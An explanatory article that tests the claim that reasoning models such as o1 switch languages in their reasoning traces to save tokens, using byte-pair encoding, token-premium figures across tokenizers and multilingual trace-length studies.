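# Tokenizer efficiency as an explanation for language switching in AI reasoning traces

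## Language switching in reasoning traces and the token-cost explanation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. A model that receives a question in English may start reasoning in English, write several steps in Chinese, and then answer in English. Researchers call this language switching, language mixing or code-switching. One proposed explanation is that the model switches to a language in which the same content takes fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. This token-cost explanation reached a wide audience in January 2025, when users of OpenAI's model o1 noticed the behaviour and began to guess at its cause.

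### The reports about o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described it as trained through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On 5 January 2025, a user posting as Nero asked on X why the model was "thinking in chinese". On 9 January, Rishab Jain asked the same about o1 pro, a version of the model, and added that none of the five or more messages in his conversation had been in Chinese. TechSpot reported further cases, on tasks ranging from simple counting to complex problems, in which o1 began in English, switched to Chinese, Persian or another language, and still gave its final answer in English. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*, which relays a TechCrunch report, also mentions Hindi and Thai.

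These anecdotes show that the switches happened, but nobody published a rate, and people are more likely to share a screenshot of Chinese than one of ordinary English. OpenAI also does not show users o1's raw trace, only a summary that a model generates from it, so users saw Chinese in the summary. The most likely reason is that the trace contained Chinese too, but no one outside the company could compare the two or count the tokens in the trace.

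Models with visible traces also switch languages, and most of the research uses them. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) defines language mixing as reasoning steps that contain tokens from languages other than the prompt's. For instance, a model deciding whether a number is a multiple of 60 might note in English that 3, 4 and 5 must all divide it, then do the three checks in Chinese. The mathematics doesn't require the switch, since a model can write each check in either language.

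Language switching has persisted beyond the first wave of reasoning models. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that English and Chinese are the most common matrix languages in mixed traces. The matrix language is the dominant one, usually the one with the most tokens. The study did not find that models mostly mix languages that are related or spoken in neighbouring places, a pattern one might expect from human bilinguals.

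### Tokens, tokenizers and training

A separate program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or part of a character. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example of "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens: "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". The tokenizer stays fixed while the model trains and runs, and each model family has its own.

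The same text can take different numbers of tokens under different tokenizers. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a nine-character Japanese birthday greeting, which takes 14 tokens under the oldest of the company's tokenizers shown and 8 under the newest. Even the newest uses two tokens for one of the characters, while it covers two other characters with a single token. Counting characters therefore doesn't show how many tokens a language needs. The number of tokens also affects the price, since OpenAI charges developers by the token.

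A model writes its trace one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far, and the software picks one. This procedure does not require the model to choose a language separately. The trace changes language when the software picks a token from another language, which usually makes further tokens of that language more probable.

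Training shapes those probabilities. Many current reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, often in mathematics or programming, and an automatic check decides whether the final answer is correct. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that models trained this way spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

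Wang and colleagues point out that the reward in this set-up depends on the final answer and leaves the steps before it unconstrained. If an attempt that switches into Chinese ends in a correct answer, the algorithm reinforces the Chinese steps along with everything else. This means that RLVR permits a trace to change language, but it doesn't establish that RLVR pushes traces towards the language with fewer tokens, which the token-cost explanation requires.

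### The early proposals

Rohan Paul, an AI engineer, gave the clearest early statement of the idea. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* quotes him as saying that "certain languages might offer tokenization efficiencies or easier mappings for specific problem types." He called these the most probable explanations and suggested that Chinese might give the model "more optimized computation paths" on certain problems. Paul offered no token counts, and his sentence joins two different ideas. Anyone with the tokenizer can look for "tokenization efficiencies" by counting tokens. "Easier mappings" would depend on how the model represents a problem internally, and a language could offer them while taking more tokens.

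Several other proposals from the same weeks also use the word "efficient" but do not concern tokens. Raj Mehta, another commentator whom Gizmodo quotes, suggested that o1 works in a shared space of abstract concepts and reasons in whichever language "maps most efficiently to the problem at hand." This matches Paul's second idea but leaves out his first. According to Slashdot, some experts thought reasoning models might be using whatever languages they find most efficient for reaching an objective, or might simply be hallucinating, but they did not explain what would make a language efficient.

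Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that the model does not know what language is: "It's all just text to it." This is a good objection to the idea that a model compares English with Chinese and chooses the better one. The token-cost explanation, properly stated, does not require such a comparison, since training could in principle favour shorter token sequences without anything in the model marking them as Chinese. But Guzdial's point does not support that explanation either, because a model that processes only text might switch languages for other reasons.

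Tiezhen Wang, a software engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, compared the models' language switching to his own. He prefers to do mathematics in Chinese "because each digit is just one syllable", which he says makes calculation crisp. This advantage comes from pronunciation, so it is different from the token-cost explanation. Tokenizers process written text, and a written trace normally uses the numeral 7 whether the surrounding words are English or Chinese. Wang also switches to English for topics such as unconscious bias because he first learned about them in English. That resembles an explanation from training data, as does the proposal by Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind that Chinese data-labelling firms had influenced the models.

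Slashdot readers debated the token-cost explanation. One guessed that many concepts fit into a single Chinese character, and so into a single token, while English needs far more text. Another replied that models work in tokens, not words, and that nobody can compare the efficiency of two languages without analysing the tokenizer's vocabulary. The reply is correct, and it also applies to Paul's version of the explanation.

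Luca Soldaini, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that any of these accounts could be settled. He told TechCrunch that observations of this type on a deployed system are "impossible to back up due to how opaque these models are." He is largely right about o1, because its traces are hidden and OpenAI has published few details of its training. OpenAI did not give Gizmodo an immediate explanation.

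The tokenizer is the exception. Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py*, a hosted copy of the source file in which OpenAI matches models to tokenizers, assigns o1 the same tokenizer as the earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists how many tokens one short greeting takes under that tokenizer: 24 in English, 24 in Chinese, 31 in Hindi and 32 in Persian. Switching from English to Chinese would therefore save no tokens on that greeting, and switching to Persian would take a third more tokens. A single greeting is very little evidence, and it contains no mathematics, but it shows that part of the explanation can be checked even for a closed model.

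### Four claims that must all hold

Paul's remark is too brief to test as it stands. Spelled out, the token-cost explanation consists of four claims:

1. The model's own tokenizer makes the other language cheaper, so that the same content takes fewer tokens in it.
2. Whole reasoning traces in that language are shorter.
3. Training, or the process of generating text, favours shorter traces strongly enough to change the language.
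4. The switches that people observe go towards the cheaper language.

All four have to be true of the same model and language pair. The explanation may therefore be right for one model and wrong for another, and evidence that Chinese takes fewer tokens with one company's tokenizer does not apply to a model with a different tokenizer.

The claim about the tokenizer is the easiest to refute. It fails if a faithful translation into the other language takes at least as many tokens as the original. The belief that Chinese saves tokens remains popular enough that *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) tested it on programming tasks ("vibe coding" is slang for programming by instructing a model in ordinary language). MiniMax-2.7 used 1.28 times as many tokens with Chinese prompts as with English ones, and GLM-5 used 0.98 times as many. These ratios compare tokens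 used on whole tasks, not on translations of fixed texts, so they reflect the models' behavior as well as their tokenizers. They are still hard to reconcile with any general rule that Chinese uses fewer tokens.

A language that takes more tokens on average could still take fewer for a particular term. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a case in which a model reasoning in Chinese uses the English word "undefined", which is one token under its tokenizer, while both Chinese alternatives take two. The token-cost explanation can therefore apply to whole languages or to particular words and phrases. Testing it for words and phrases requires comparing the token count of what the model wrote at the switch with that of a translation. The effect of token count is still hard to isolate, because terms like "undefined" may also be clearer and less ambiguous, as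 the paper suggests.

Using fewer tokens per statement does not guarantee a shorter trace. The length of a trace is roughly the number of statements multiplied by the average number of tokens per statement. If each statement takes 10 per cent fewer tokens in Chinese, but the model makes 20 per cent more statements because it repeats itself or checks more, the trace is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times the English length. Verbosity, meaning how much a model says in a language, can also be lower outside English. *EfficientXLang* (2025) reports that reasoning outside English often uses fewer tokens, but a trace may be short because the model skipped steps. The second claim would therefore be weaker if traces in the language that supposedly needs fewer tokens were no shorter on the same problems, or if the savings disappeared when only correct solutions were compared. If the traces are shorter only because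 the model says less, the claim is true but the tokenizer is not the reason.

Even a real token saving can explain language switching only if something makes it affect the model's behaviour, and a reward for correct final answers does not obviously do so. A training scheme might subtract points for length, or cut off long attempts before they reach an answer, so that only the shorter ones earn a reward. Without some such pressure on length, it is difficult to see why a model would come to favour languages that need fewer tokens, since the software that picks the next token does not take into account how many more will follow. OpenAI reported that o1 performed better with more time spent thinking, which gives no reason to expect a general tendency towards brevity. Any pressure on length must also be strong enough to outweigh any loss of accuracy in the new language. The third claim would be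 doubtful if models switched just as often after training without such pressure, or if the pressure shortened their traces without affecting which language they used.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) found that, during RLVR, reasoning in a target language can give way to the language that dominated pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large quantities of text. In the paper's example, a model answers incorrectly while reasoning in Ukrainian and correctly after it has switched to English. Accuracy seems to explain this switch more naturally than token cost does. But the example counts against token cost only if English did not also need fewer tokens under that model's tokenizer. When the language with better results also needs fewer tokens, both explanations predict the same switch.

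That problem also affects the fourth claim, because the direction of a switch is informative only once we know which language needs fewer tokens. Switches into the language that needs more tokens would count against the explanation, as would frequent switches both ways between the same two languages on the same kind of content. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* found its largest effect in switches from Chinese to English, the opposite of the direction people asked about after the o1 reports. The paper tested QwQ-32B-preview, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics questions. The model mixed languages in 77.4 per cent of its answers to Chinese prompts, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem, and in 0.6 per cent of its answers to English prompts. The paper interprets this as evidence that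 English is the model's dominant or preferred language for reasoning. For token cost to explain the same figures, English would have to need fewer tokens than Chinese at the points where the model switched.

Like other recent work, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* reports that language mixing often serves a "quote-and-think" function, in which the model repeats a phrase from the question in its original language and reasons about it in another. The question determines the language of the quoted phrase, however many tokens it takes, so switches made to quote the question should be counted differently from the rest.

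## How a tokenizer makes one script cheaper than another

A model's tokenizer, which developers build before training the model, determines whether one language takes fewer tokens than another. Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining pieces of text that often occur side by side. A language takes fewer tokens when BPE joins its common words and phrases into single tokens instead of leaving them in small pieces.

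### From bytes to tokens

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, a standard that represents each character with one to four bytes. A basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two. A common Chinese character takes three, as does a character in Thai or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary of 256 entries can already represent any text in any language, although the sequences are very long. BPE shortens them as follows:

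1. Cut a large sample of text into bytes and start the vocabulary with the 256 byte values.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the sample.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary, and replace the pair with it throughout the sample.
4. Repeat the count and the merge until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

The Chinese word 因此 ("therefore") shows how this works. It has two characters and six bytes, which programmers write as E5 9B A0 for 因 and E6 AD A4 for 此. Suppose that a small sample contains 因 1,500 times and 此 1,200 times, that the two form the word 因此 in 900 places, and that no other pair in the sample is as common. BPE then makes these merges:

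| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | 因此 after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | E5, 9B, A0, E6, AD, A4 (6 tokens) |
| 1 | E5 and 9B | 1,500 | E5 9B, A0, E6, AD, A4 (5 tokens) |
| 2 | E5 9B and A0 | 1,500 | 因, E6, AD, A4 (4 tokens) |
| 3 | E6 and AD | 1,200 | 因, E6 AD, A4 (3 tokens) |
| 4 | E6 AD and A4 | 1,200 | 因, 此 (2 tokens) |
| 5 | 因 and 此 | 900 | 因此 (1 token) |

Suppose the same sample contains 龘, a rare character for dragons in flight, only twice. Its bytes are E9 BE 98. If the vocabulary is full after the fifth merge, this character takes three tokens, while the two-character word takes one. With a larger sample, 龘 might take two, because its first two bytes also begin the common character 龙 ("dragon"), which would probably make that pair frequent enough for BPE to merge.

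Real vocabularies are much larger. OpenAI's o200k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-4o and o1, has 200,019 entries. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 151,669 (Gubler, 2026, *Tokka-Bench*), and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 128,815 (*BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, 2026). Once the vocabulary is full, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to every new text.

The choice of sample therefore has lasting and sometimes odd effects. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for the Japanese name of the god Zeus but needs three for 言, a far more common character that means "to say". The name must have appeared often in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary.

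Most tokenizers also split text at spaces before merging, and no token may cross a split. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (*A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, 2026) point out that "of the" therefore takes at least two tokens under GPT-4o's tokenizer. Chinese has no spaces between words, so BPE can in principle turn a frequent phrase of several words into one token. When Arimbur and colleagues let merges cross spaces, their tokenizer used 14 per cent fewer tokens for English at the same vocabulary size. So any advantage Chinese has over English may come partly from the rule about spaces, which developers could change.

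### Fertility and token premium

Researchers measure the cost of a language in two main ways. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. For a text in language L with N(L) tokens and W(L) words:

F(L) = N(L) / W(L)

The token premium compares the same content in two languages under one tokenizer:

P(L) = N(L) / N(English)

A premium of 1 means that a language needs as many tokens as English for the same text, a premium of 2 means that it needs twice as many, and a premium below 1 means that it needs fewer. Measuring the premium requires parallel text, the same passages in every language, usually from human translators. Some studies divide the total token counts, while others, such as *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), compute the ratio for each sentence and take the average. The results can differ slightly because the average gives a short sentence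 as much weight as a long one.

The premium is the relevant measure for the token-cost explanation, because fertility leaves out how many words a language needs:

P(L) = [F(L) / F(English)] × [W(L) / W(English)]

If a language uses 1.25 times as many tokens per word as English but 20 per cent fewer words for the same content, its premium is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. It needs the same number of tokens as English despite its higher fertility. Some papers, including *The African Language Tax* (2026), nevertheless use the ratio of fertilities as the premium. That paper's figures for French and English on o200k_base, 1.439 and 1.218 tokens per word, give French a premium of 1.18. A count of whole texts, described below, gives 1.32. The two studies used different texts, which may explain some of the gap, but French translations also tend to have more words than their English originals, and the ratio of fertilities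 leaves out that difference.

Fertility is even less useful for Chinese and Thai, because neither script marks where a word ends and researchers choose different units to count. *FineWeb2* (2025) counts tokens per "real" word and reports values for Thai from 1.78 to 4.87, depending on the tokenizer. Gubler counts tokens per character for both languages and reports 0.37 for Thai on Google's Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Chinese on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The 0.37 for Thai can't be compared with the roughly 1.3 for English on OpenAI's gpt-oss, because the English figure is tokens per word. Gubler warns against comparing languages this way and uses these measures only to compare tokenizers on the same language.

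Characters per token can mislead just as badly. *Mythbuster* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the study of Chinese and English programming prompts mentioned earlier, cites an informal count for GPT-4o's tokenizer of 4.75 characters per token in English and 1.33 in Chinese. The ratio of 3.6 overstates English's advantage because Chinese needs only about 0.34 times as many characters for the same sentences, according to Petrov and colleagues. Chinese would therefore need roughly 0.34 × 4.75 / 1.33 = 1.21 times as many tokens as English. This estimate is crude because the numbers come from different texts, but it is far below 3.6.

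Ren and colleagues found that the tokenizer of ChatGLM3-6B, an older model in the Chinese GLM family, averaged 2.69 characters per token in English and 2.16 in Chinese. The Chinese versions of their texts still needed 7.7 per cent fewer tokens in total, because they contained far fewer characters.

The number of bytes per character is no better as a guide. A Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter one, but Petrov and colleagues found that Chinese sentences take only 0.93 times as many bytes as English ones. The ratio is 1.20 for Korean, 1.60 for Arabic, 1.89 for Bulgarian (which uses Cyrillic) and 2.55 for Hindi. Before any merges, each byte is one token, so Chinese needs slightly fewer tokens than English and Hindi needs far more. After merges, Chinese still needs fewer tokens than English if its tokens hold, on average, more than 93 per cent as many bytes as English tokens.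 Whether they do depends on how many merges the tokenizer has for Chinese.

### The first broad survey

Petrov and colleagues made the first broad comparison on parallel text, though it is now mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced many of the tokenizers. They used FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia that human translators translated into 200 languages. With cl100k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI used for ChatGPT and GPT-4 at the time, every other language needed substantially more tokens than English for the same text. They reported ratios to English of 1.55 for Spanish, 1.91 for Chinese, 2.38 for Korean, 3.04 for Arabic and 4.79 for Hindi. The highest was 15.05, for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

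Some other tokenizers used fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. The Chinese premium was 0.95 with BLOOM and 0.97 with XLM-R, both multilingual models. With RoCBert, a model built for Chinese, English took 2.60 times as many tokens as Chinese.

The survey has limits that also apply to later work. FLORES-200 contains many English names and institutions, which may favour English. A sentence can have several good translations of different lengths, so a premium based on one translation depends partly on that translator's choices.

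### Premiums for newer tokenizers

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) provides the most useful recent figures for models whose reasoning traces researchers have studied. Câmara counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven tokenizers. The table below shows results for four: OpenAI's older cl100k_base and its successor o200k_base, and the tokenizers of Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3.

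| Language | cl100k_base | o200k_base | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.70 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Arabic | 2.72 | 1.19 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Korean | 2.43 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Russian | 2.61 | 1.37 | 1.74 | 1.54 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 5.15 | 2.97 |
| Thai | none found | none found | none found | none found |

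Every language except Chinese takes more tokens than English on all four tokenizers. Switching from English to Korean, Arabic, Russian, Spanish or Hindi would therefore increase the token count, at least on text like this. The size of the increase depends heavily on the tokenizer. The same Hindi text takes about one and a half times as many tokens as English on o200k_base and more than five times as many on Qwen 2.5.

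The low Chinese premiums on Qwen and DeepSeek arise because those tokenizers encode Chinese in fewer tokens, not because they handle English badly. *The African Language Tax* reports almost the same English fertility for all three families: 1.218 on o200k_base, 1.225 on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.252 on Qwen 3. A given Chinese text would take roughly a third more tokens on o200k_base than on DeepSeek-V3.

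These numbers come from *Inherited Weights*, a preprint that relies on one legal document and whose only author, Câmara, founded a company that develops language models. But Câmara has released the counts and the script, and the tokenizers are public, so anyone can check the results. Some independent figures also agree well. Using FLORES-200, Arimbur and colleagues found a Hindi premium of 1.57 on o200k_base, close to Câmara's 1.53.

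The premium does depend on the choice of text, though. On cl100k_base, which both studies measured, Câmara found premiums of 1.70 for Chinese and 5.41 for Hindi, while Petrov and colleagues found 1.91 and 4.79. For Vietnamese, Câmara's figure is 4.45 and the earlier survey's is 2.45, a gap too wide to be explained by the usual variation between texts. Even two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the same declaration had premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 under one tokenizer. A premium within about 10 per cent of 1 therefore seems too small a difference to show which language needs more tokens.

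### Thai and the mmPISA-bench figures

Thai is missing from Câmara's sample, and a search turned up no published premium for it on o200k_base, Qwen or DeepSeek. The nearest evidence is in *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026), which tested two commercial model families on 25 questions in 43 languages. The questions come from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, and have official human translations. Comparing input token counts for the same questions across languages gives a premium even when a company doesn't publish its tokenizer.

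For Anthropic's Claude models, Thai had the highest input-token premium, at 2.71. English took the fewest tokens of any language. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Greek had the highest premium, at 1.84. Thai was also among the 43 languages, so its premium on GPT-5.1 can't have been higher. Arimbur and colleagues describe o200k_base as the tokenizer of OpenAI's current models, so 1.84 is probably a fair upper limit for Thai on that tokenizer with this kind of text.

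These ratios are lower than they would be for the questions alone, because each input also included the same short English instruction. The effect should be small, since the average question took several hundred tokens. Sapenov and Savelka do not report a separate figure for Chinese.

### Is Chinese cheaper than English?

On o200k_base, Chinese takes somewhat more tokens than English. Câmara's premium is 1.13, and the rough estimate from characters per token was 1.21. OpenAI's short sample greeting also showed no saving. When o1, which uses this tokenizer, switched from English to Chinese, it most likely moved to a language that takes more tokens on average. The same is true of its reported switches to Hindi. The general claim that Chinese saves tokens therefore does not hold for o1, though some words or phrases may take fewer tokens in Chinese.

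DeepSeek-V3 shows the clearest reduction in tokens, with a Chinese premium of 0.84. Changing the text usually makes less than this 16 per cent difference, although testing a second parallel text would make the result more secure.

The evidence on Qwen conflicts. Câmara found a premium of 0.90 for Chinese with Qwen 2.5, meaning it took 10 per cent fewer tokens than English. Ren and colleagues found that Chinese took 2.5 per cent more tokens than English with the earlier Qwen2-7B tokenizer. They compared English and translated Chinese versions of 23 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of programming problems. Legal Chinese is unusually terse, which may explain the lower count in Câmara's data. Chinese and English probably take about the same number of tokens on Qwen, though Chinese may take slightly fewer in formal prose.

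The only figure found for GLM is from the old ChatGLM3-6B tokenizer, which used 0.923 times as many tokens for the Chinese bug reports as for the English ones. This may not hold for GLM-5, because its developers could have changed the vocabulary since. On Claude, Chinese takes more tokens than English, since English took the fewest of all 43 languages, but the size of the difference is unknown.

The bug reports also show why a premium measured on ordinary prose overstates what a model could save in practice. On cl100k_base, Ren and colleagues found a Chinese-to-English ratio of only 1.15, far below the 1.70 and 1.91 from legal and encyclopedic text. Bug reports contain a lot of program code, which translators leave alone and which takes the same number of tokens in both versions. If a share s of the English tokens stays the same in either language, the ratio for the whole text is:

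s + (1 − s) × P

Mathematical reasoning also contains much language-neutral material, such as numerals, symbols and equations. If this material made up half of the tokens in an English trace, a premium of 0.84 on the words would give a ratio of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.92 for the whole trace, assuming the model wrote the same steps in Chinese. DeepSeek's token saving would shrink from 16 per cent to 8 per cent. Neutral material cannot move a ratio from below 1 to above 1, so it doesn't explain why Qwen's ratio was above 1 on the bug reports.

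### Why languages with much training text get low premiums

BPE builds its vocabulary by repeatedly adding the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens in its training sample. A language that makes up a large part of the sample has more frequent pairs, so it gets more of the vocabulary and its text needs fewer tokens. Gubler encoded two megabytes of Chinese and found that Kimi K2's tokenizer used about 42,000 different tokens, while GPT-2's used 6,500. He considers the strong results of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 on Chinese consistent with training data rich in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

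*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* finds that Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are poorly tokenized even though they are widely spoken. It suggests that the text in training corpora doesn't match what people speak, possibly because many speakers of these languages write in English online to reach a larger audience.

Arimbur and colleagues tested the effect of the training sample directly. Their tokenizer had the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's but needed more tokens on 44 of 204 languages. They then built a variant with the same vocabulary size and three times as much training text for those 44. The variant beat GPT-4o's tokenizer on 33 more languages, but lost to it on 8 where the earlier version had won, including Korean, Polish and Swedish. English also got slightly worse, going from 0.941 to 0.957 times GPT-4o's token count. When the vocabulary size is fixed, adding tokens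 for some languages leaves fewer for others.

Adding vocabulary entries for one language need not lengthen another's text by as much, because each language gains less and less from extra entries. Petrov and colleagues calculated that English text would become only 10 per cent longer if cl100k_base kept just a third of its vocabulary. Arimbur and colleagues increased the English text in their sample from 120 million to 200 million characters, with smaller changes for other languages, and the English token count hardly changed. These diminishing returns help to explain how DeepSeek's and Qwen's tokenizers can encode Chinese in few tokens while keeping English almost as compact as it is on OpenAI's.

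A larger vocabulary can make tokenization less equal across languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) examined a version of BPE that limits how poorly the worst-served language is tokenized. As the vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 entries, English still gained more than the Southeast Asian languages in the study, and the gap between them widened by 36 per cent.

The amount of text explains only part of the difference. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trained tokenizers on parallel data, with the same content in every language, and found that this did little to reduce the differences. Removing the rule that splits text at spaces reduced them substantially. The paper concludes that much of the variation comes from how a tokenizer's design interacts with features of each language. Shared spelling probably plays a role too. Petrov and colleagues give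 the example of "hotel", which many European languages spell identically and can represent with the same token, while no other language shares the Korean spelling.

Languages with more training text still tend to have lower premiums, which complicates any test of whether models switch languages to save tokens. Developers don't have to train the tokenizer and the model on the same mix of languages, but the two mixes tend to be similar. A language with plenty of text then takes few tokens to write and is also familiar to the model. If a DeepSeek model switched from Korean, with a premium of 1.55, to Chinese, with 0.84, it would save tokens and would probably also move to a language in which it had far more training. Switches between English and Chinese on the same model are more informative, because both languages have abundant training text but Chinese takes fewer tokens.

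## How many tokens whole reasoning traces take in different languages

The length of a whole trace depends on both verbosity and the token premium, so comparisons across languages have to separate the two.

### Separating token cost from verbosity

Let T(L) be the average number of tokens in a model's traces in language L, on a fixed set of problems. Suppose a translator puts those traces faithfully into English and the translations average T(L→English) tokens. Then:

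T(L) / T(English) = [T(L) / T(L→English)] × [T(L→English) / T(English)]

The first bracket compares the same content in two languages, so it is the token premium for these traces. The second compares two English texts, so the tokenizer's treatment of L drops out and only the amount the model wrote remains. In words:

trace-length ratio = token premium × verbosity ratio

Verbosity here covers both the number of steps and the number of words the model spends on each step.

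In *EfficientXLang*, DeepSeek-R1's traces on mathematics problems averaged 3,009 tokens in Chinese and 3,816 in English, a ratio of 0.79. The tokenizer's share of that saving depends on the premium. Câmara's figure for Chinese prose on DeepSeek's tokenizer is 0.84. If that figure also holds for R1's traces, the verbosity ratio is 0.79 / 0.84 = 0.94, and the content of the English traces would take about 3,205 tokens in Chinese. The tokenizer would then account for 611 of the 807 tokens saved, and R1 would have saved the other 196 by writing a little less.

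If language-neutral material such as equations makes up half of the English tokens, the premium for the whole trace is 0.92 instead, and the verbosity ratio falls to 0.86. The tokenizer then accounts for 305 of the 807 tokens saved. So the tokenizer's share of the saving could be about three-quarters or less than two-fifths, depending on how much of the trace consists of words.

### Trace lengths in eight languages

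In *EfficientXLang*, Sanchit Ahuja and two colleagues tested whether English is the most token-efficient language for reasoning. They wrote their instructions in English and told three open models to reason in one of eight languages (English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Korean or Turkish) and give the final answer in English. The models were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B (Qwen 3 for short) and QwQ-32B, which the paper lists as Qwen 2.5 because Alibaba built it on that model.

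The problems came from two easier sets, MATH500 and AMC23 (the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions), and two harder ones, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination). The researchers sampled 16 traces per problem, of up to 32,768 tokens each, and used a language-identification program to check whether the model had used the assigned language. Because they assigned the language, their results show how long traces are in each language, but not whether a model would switch to it unprompted.

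R1 provides the best test because it nearly always reasoned in the assigned language. It did so in at least 97 per cent of traces for every language except Arabic, where the figure was 90 per cent. The table sets its trace lengths beside Câmara's premiums for DeepSeek's tokenizer. The second-to-last column shows the implied verbosity ratio if the premium applies to the whole trace, and the last column shows it if half of the English tokens are language-neutral.

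| Language | Mean tokens | Ratio to English | Premium on prose | Verbosity, full premium | Verbosity, half neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,816 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Korean | 2,140 | 0.56 | 1.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 2,677 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Arabic | 2,738 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 3,009 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Russian | 3,276 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
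| Turkish | 3,498 | 0.92 | none found | | |
| Hindi | 3,521 | 0.92 | 2.97 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Traces in every other language were shorter on average than in English, by 44 per cent in Korean, 21 per cent in Chinese and 8 per cent in Hindi. Korean had the shortest traces and Chinese the fourth shortest. If the tokenizer determined trace length, Chinese would have the shortest, since it is the only language with a premium below 1, and Korean would have close to the longest. Hindi is the only language whose rank matches its premium.

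Across the six non-English languages with a known premium, the rank correlation between premium and trace length is 0.2, and without Hindi it is −0.4. A correlation of 1 would mean that languages with lower premiums always had shorter traces, and −1 that they always had longer ones. Six languages are too few to establish a correlation, but there is no sign of the close match expected if tokenizer efficiency explained language switching.

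The tokenizer should have made traces in Korean, Spanish, Arabic, Russian and Hindi longer than those in English. They were shorter because R1 wrote much less, roughly a third to two-thirds as much as in English, depending on the language and on how many extra tokens it is assumed to need for the same content. Among the languages compared, the tokenizer could have shortened traces only in Chinese.

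Qwen 3 gives a similar result in Russian. It complied in 99.6 per cent of the Russian traces, which averaged 3,932 tokens, 36 per cent fewer than the 6,123 in English. Câmara's Russian premium for the earlier Qwen 2.5 tokenizer is 1.74. If Qwen 3's is similar, the same content would have taken more tokens in Russian, so the Russian traces must have been shorter because they were less verbose. The Chinese traces averaged 4,427 tokens, 28 per cent fewer than the English ones. Chinese and English take about the same number of tokens on Qwen's tokenizers, so most of this difference is probably due to lower verbosity as well.

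R1's results on the separate problem sets support the same conclusion. Its Hindi traces were 18 per cent shorter than the English ones on MATH500 and 26 per cent shorter on AIME 2025, but 1 per cent longer on AMC23 and 14 per cent longer on AIME 2024. Its Turkish traces were 12 per cent longer than the English ones on AMC23 and 11 per cent longer on AIME 2024. These figures contradict the paper's statement that multilingual reasoning saves tokens "across all settings". They also suggest that the tokenizer has a limited role, because the Hindi premium should be much the same on one set of competition problems as on another and so can't explain a swing from 26 per cent shorter to 14 per cent longer.

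### What the shorter traces leave out

Ahuja and colleagues tested the tokenizer's role by having GPT-4o translate the non-English traces into English, then comparing the translations' lengths with those of traces originally written in English. This comparison estimates the verbosity ratio directly. If Korean traces were short only because of how the tokenizer handles Korean, their translations would be as long as the traces originally written in English. *EfficientXLang* reports that the translations were still significantly shorter and concludes that the models reason differently outside English.

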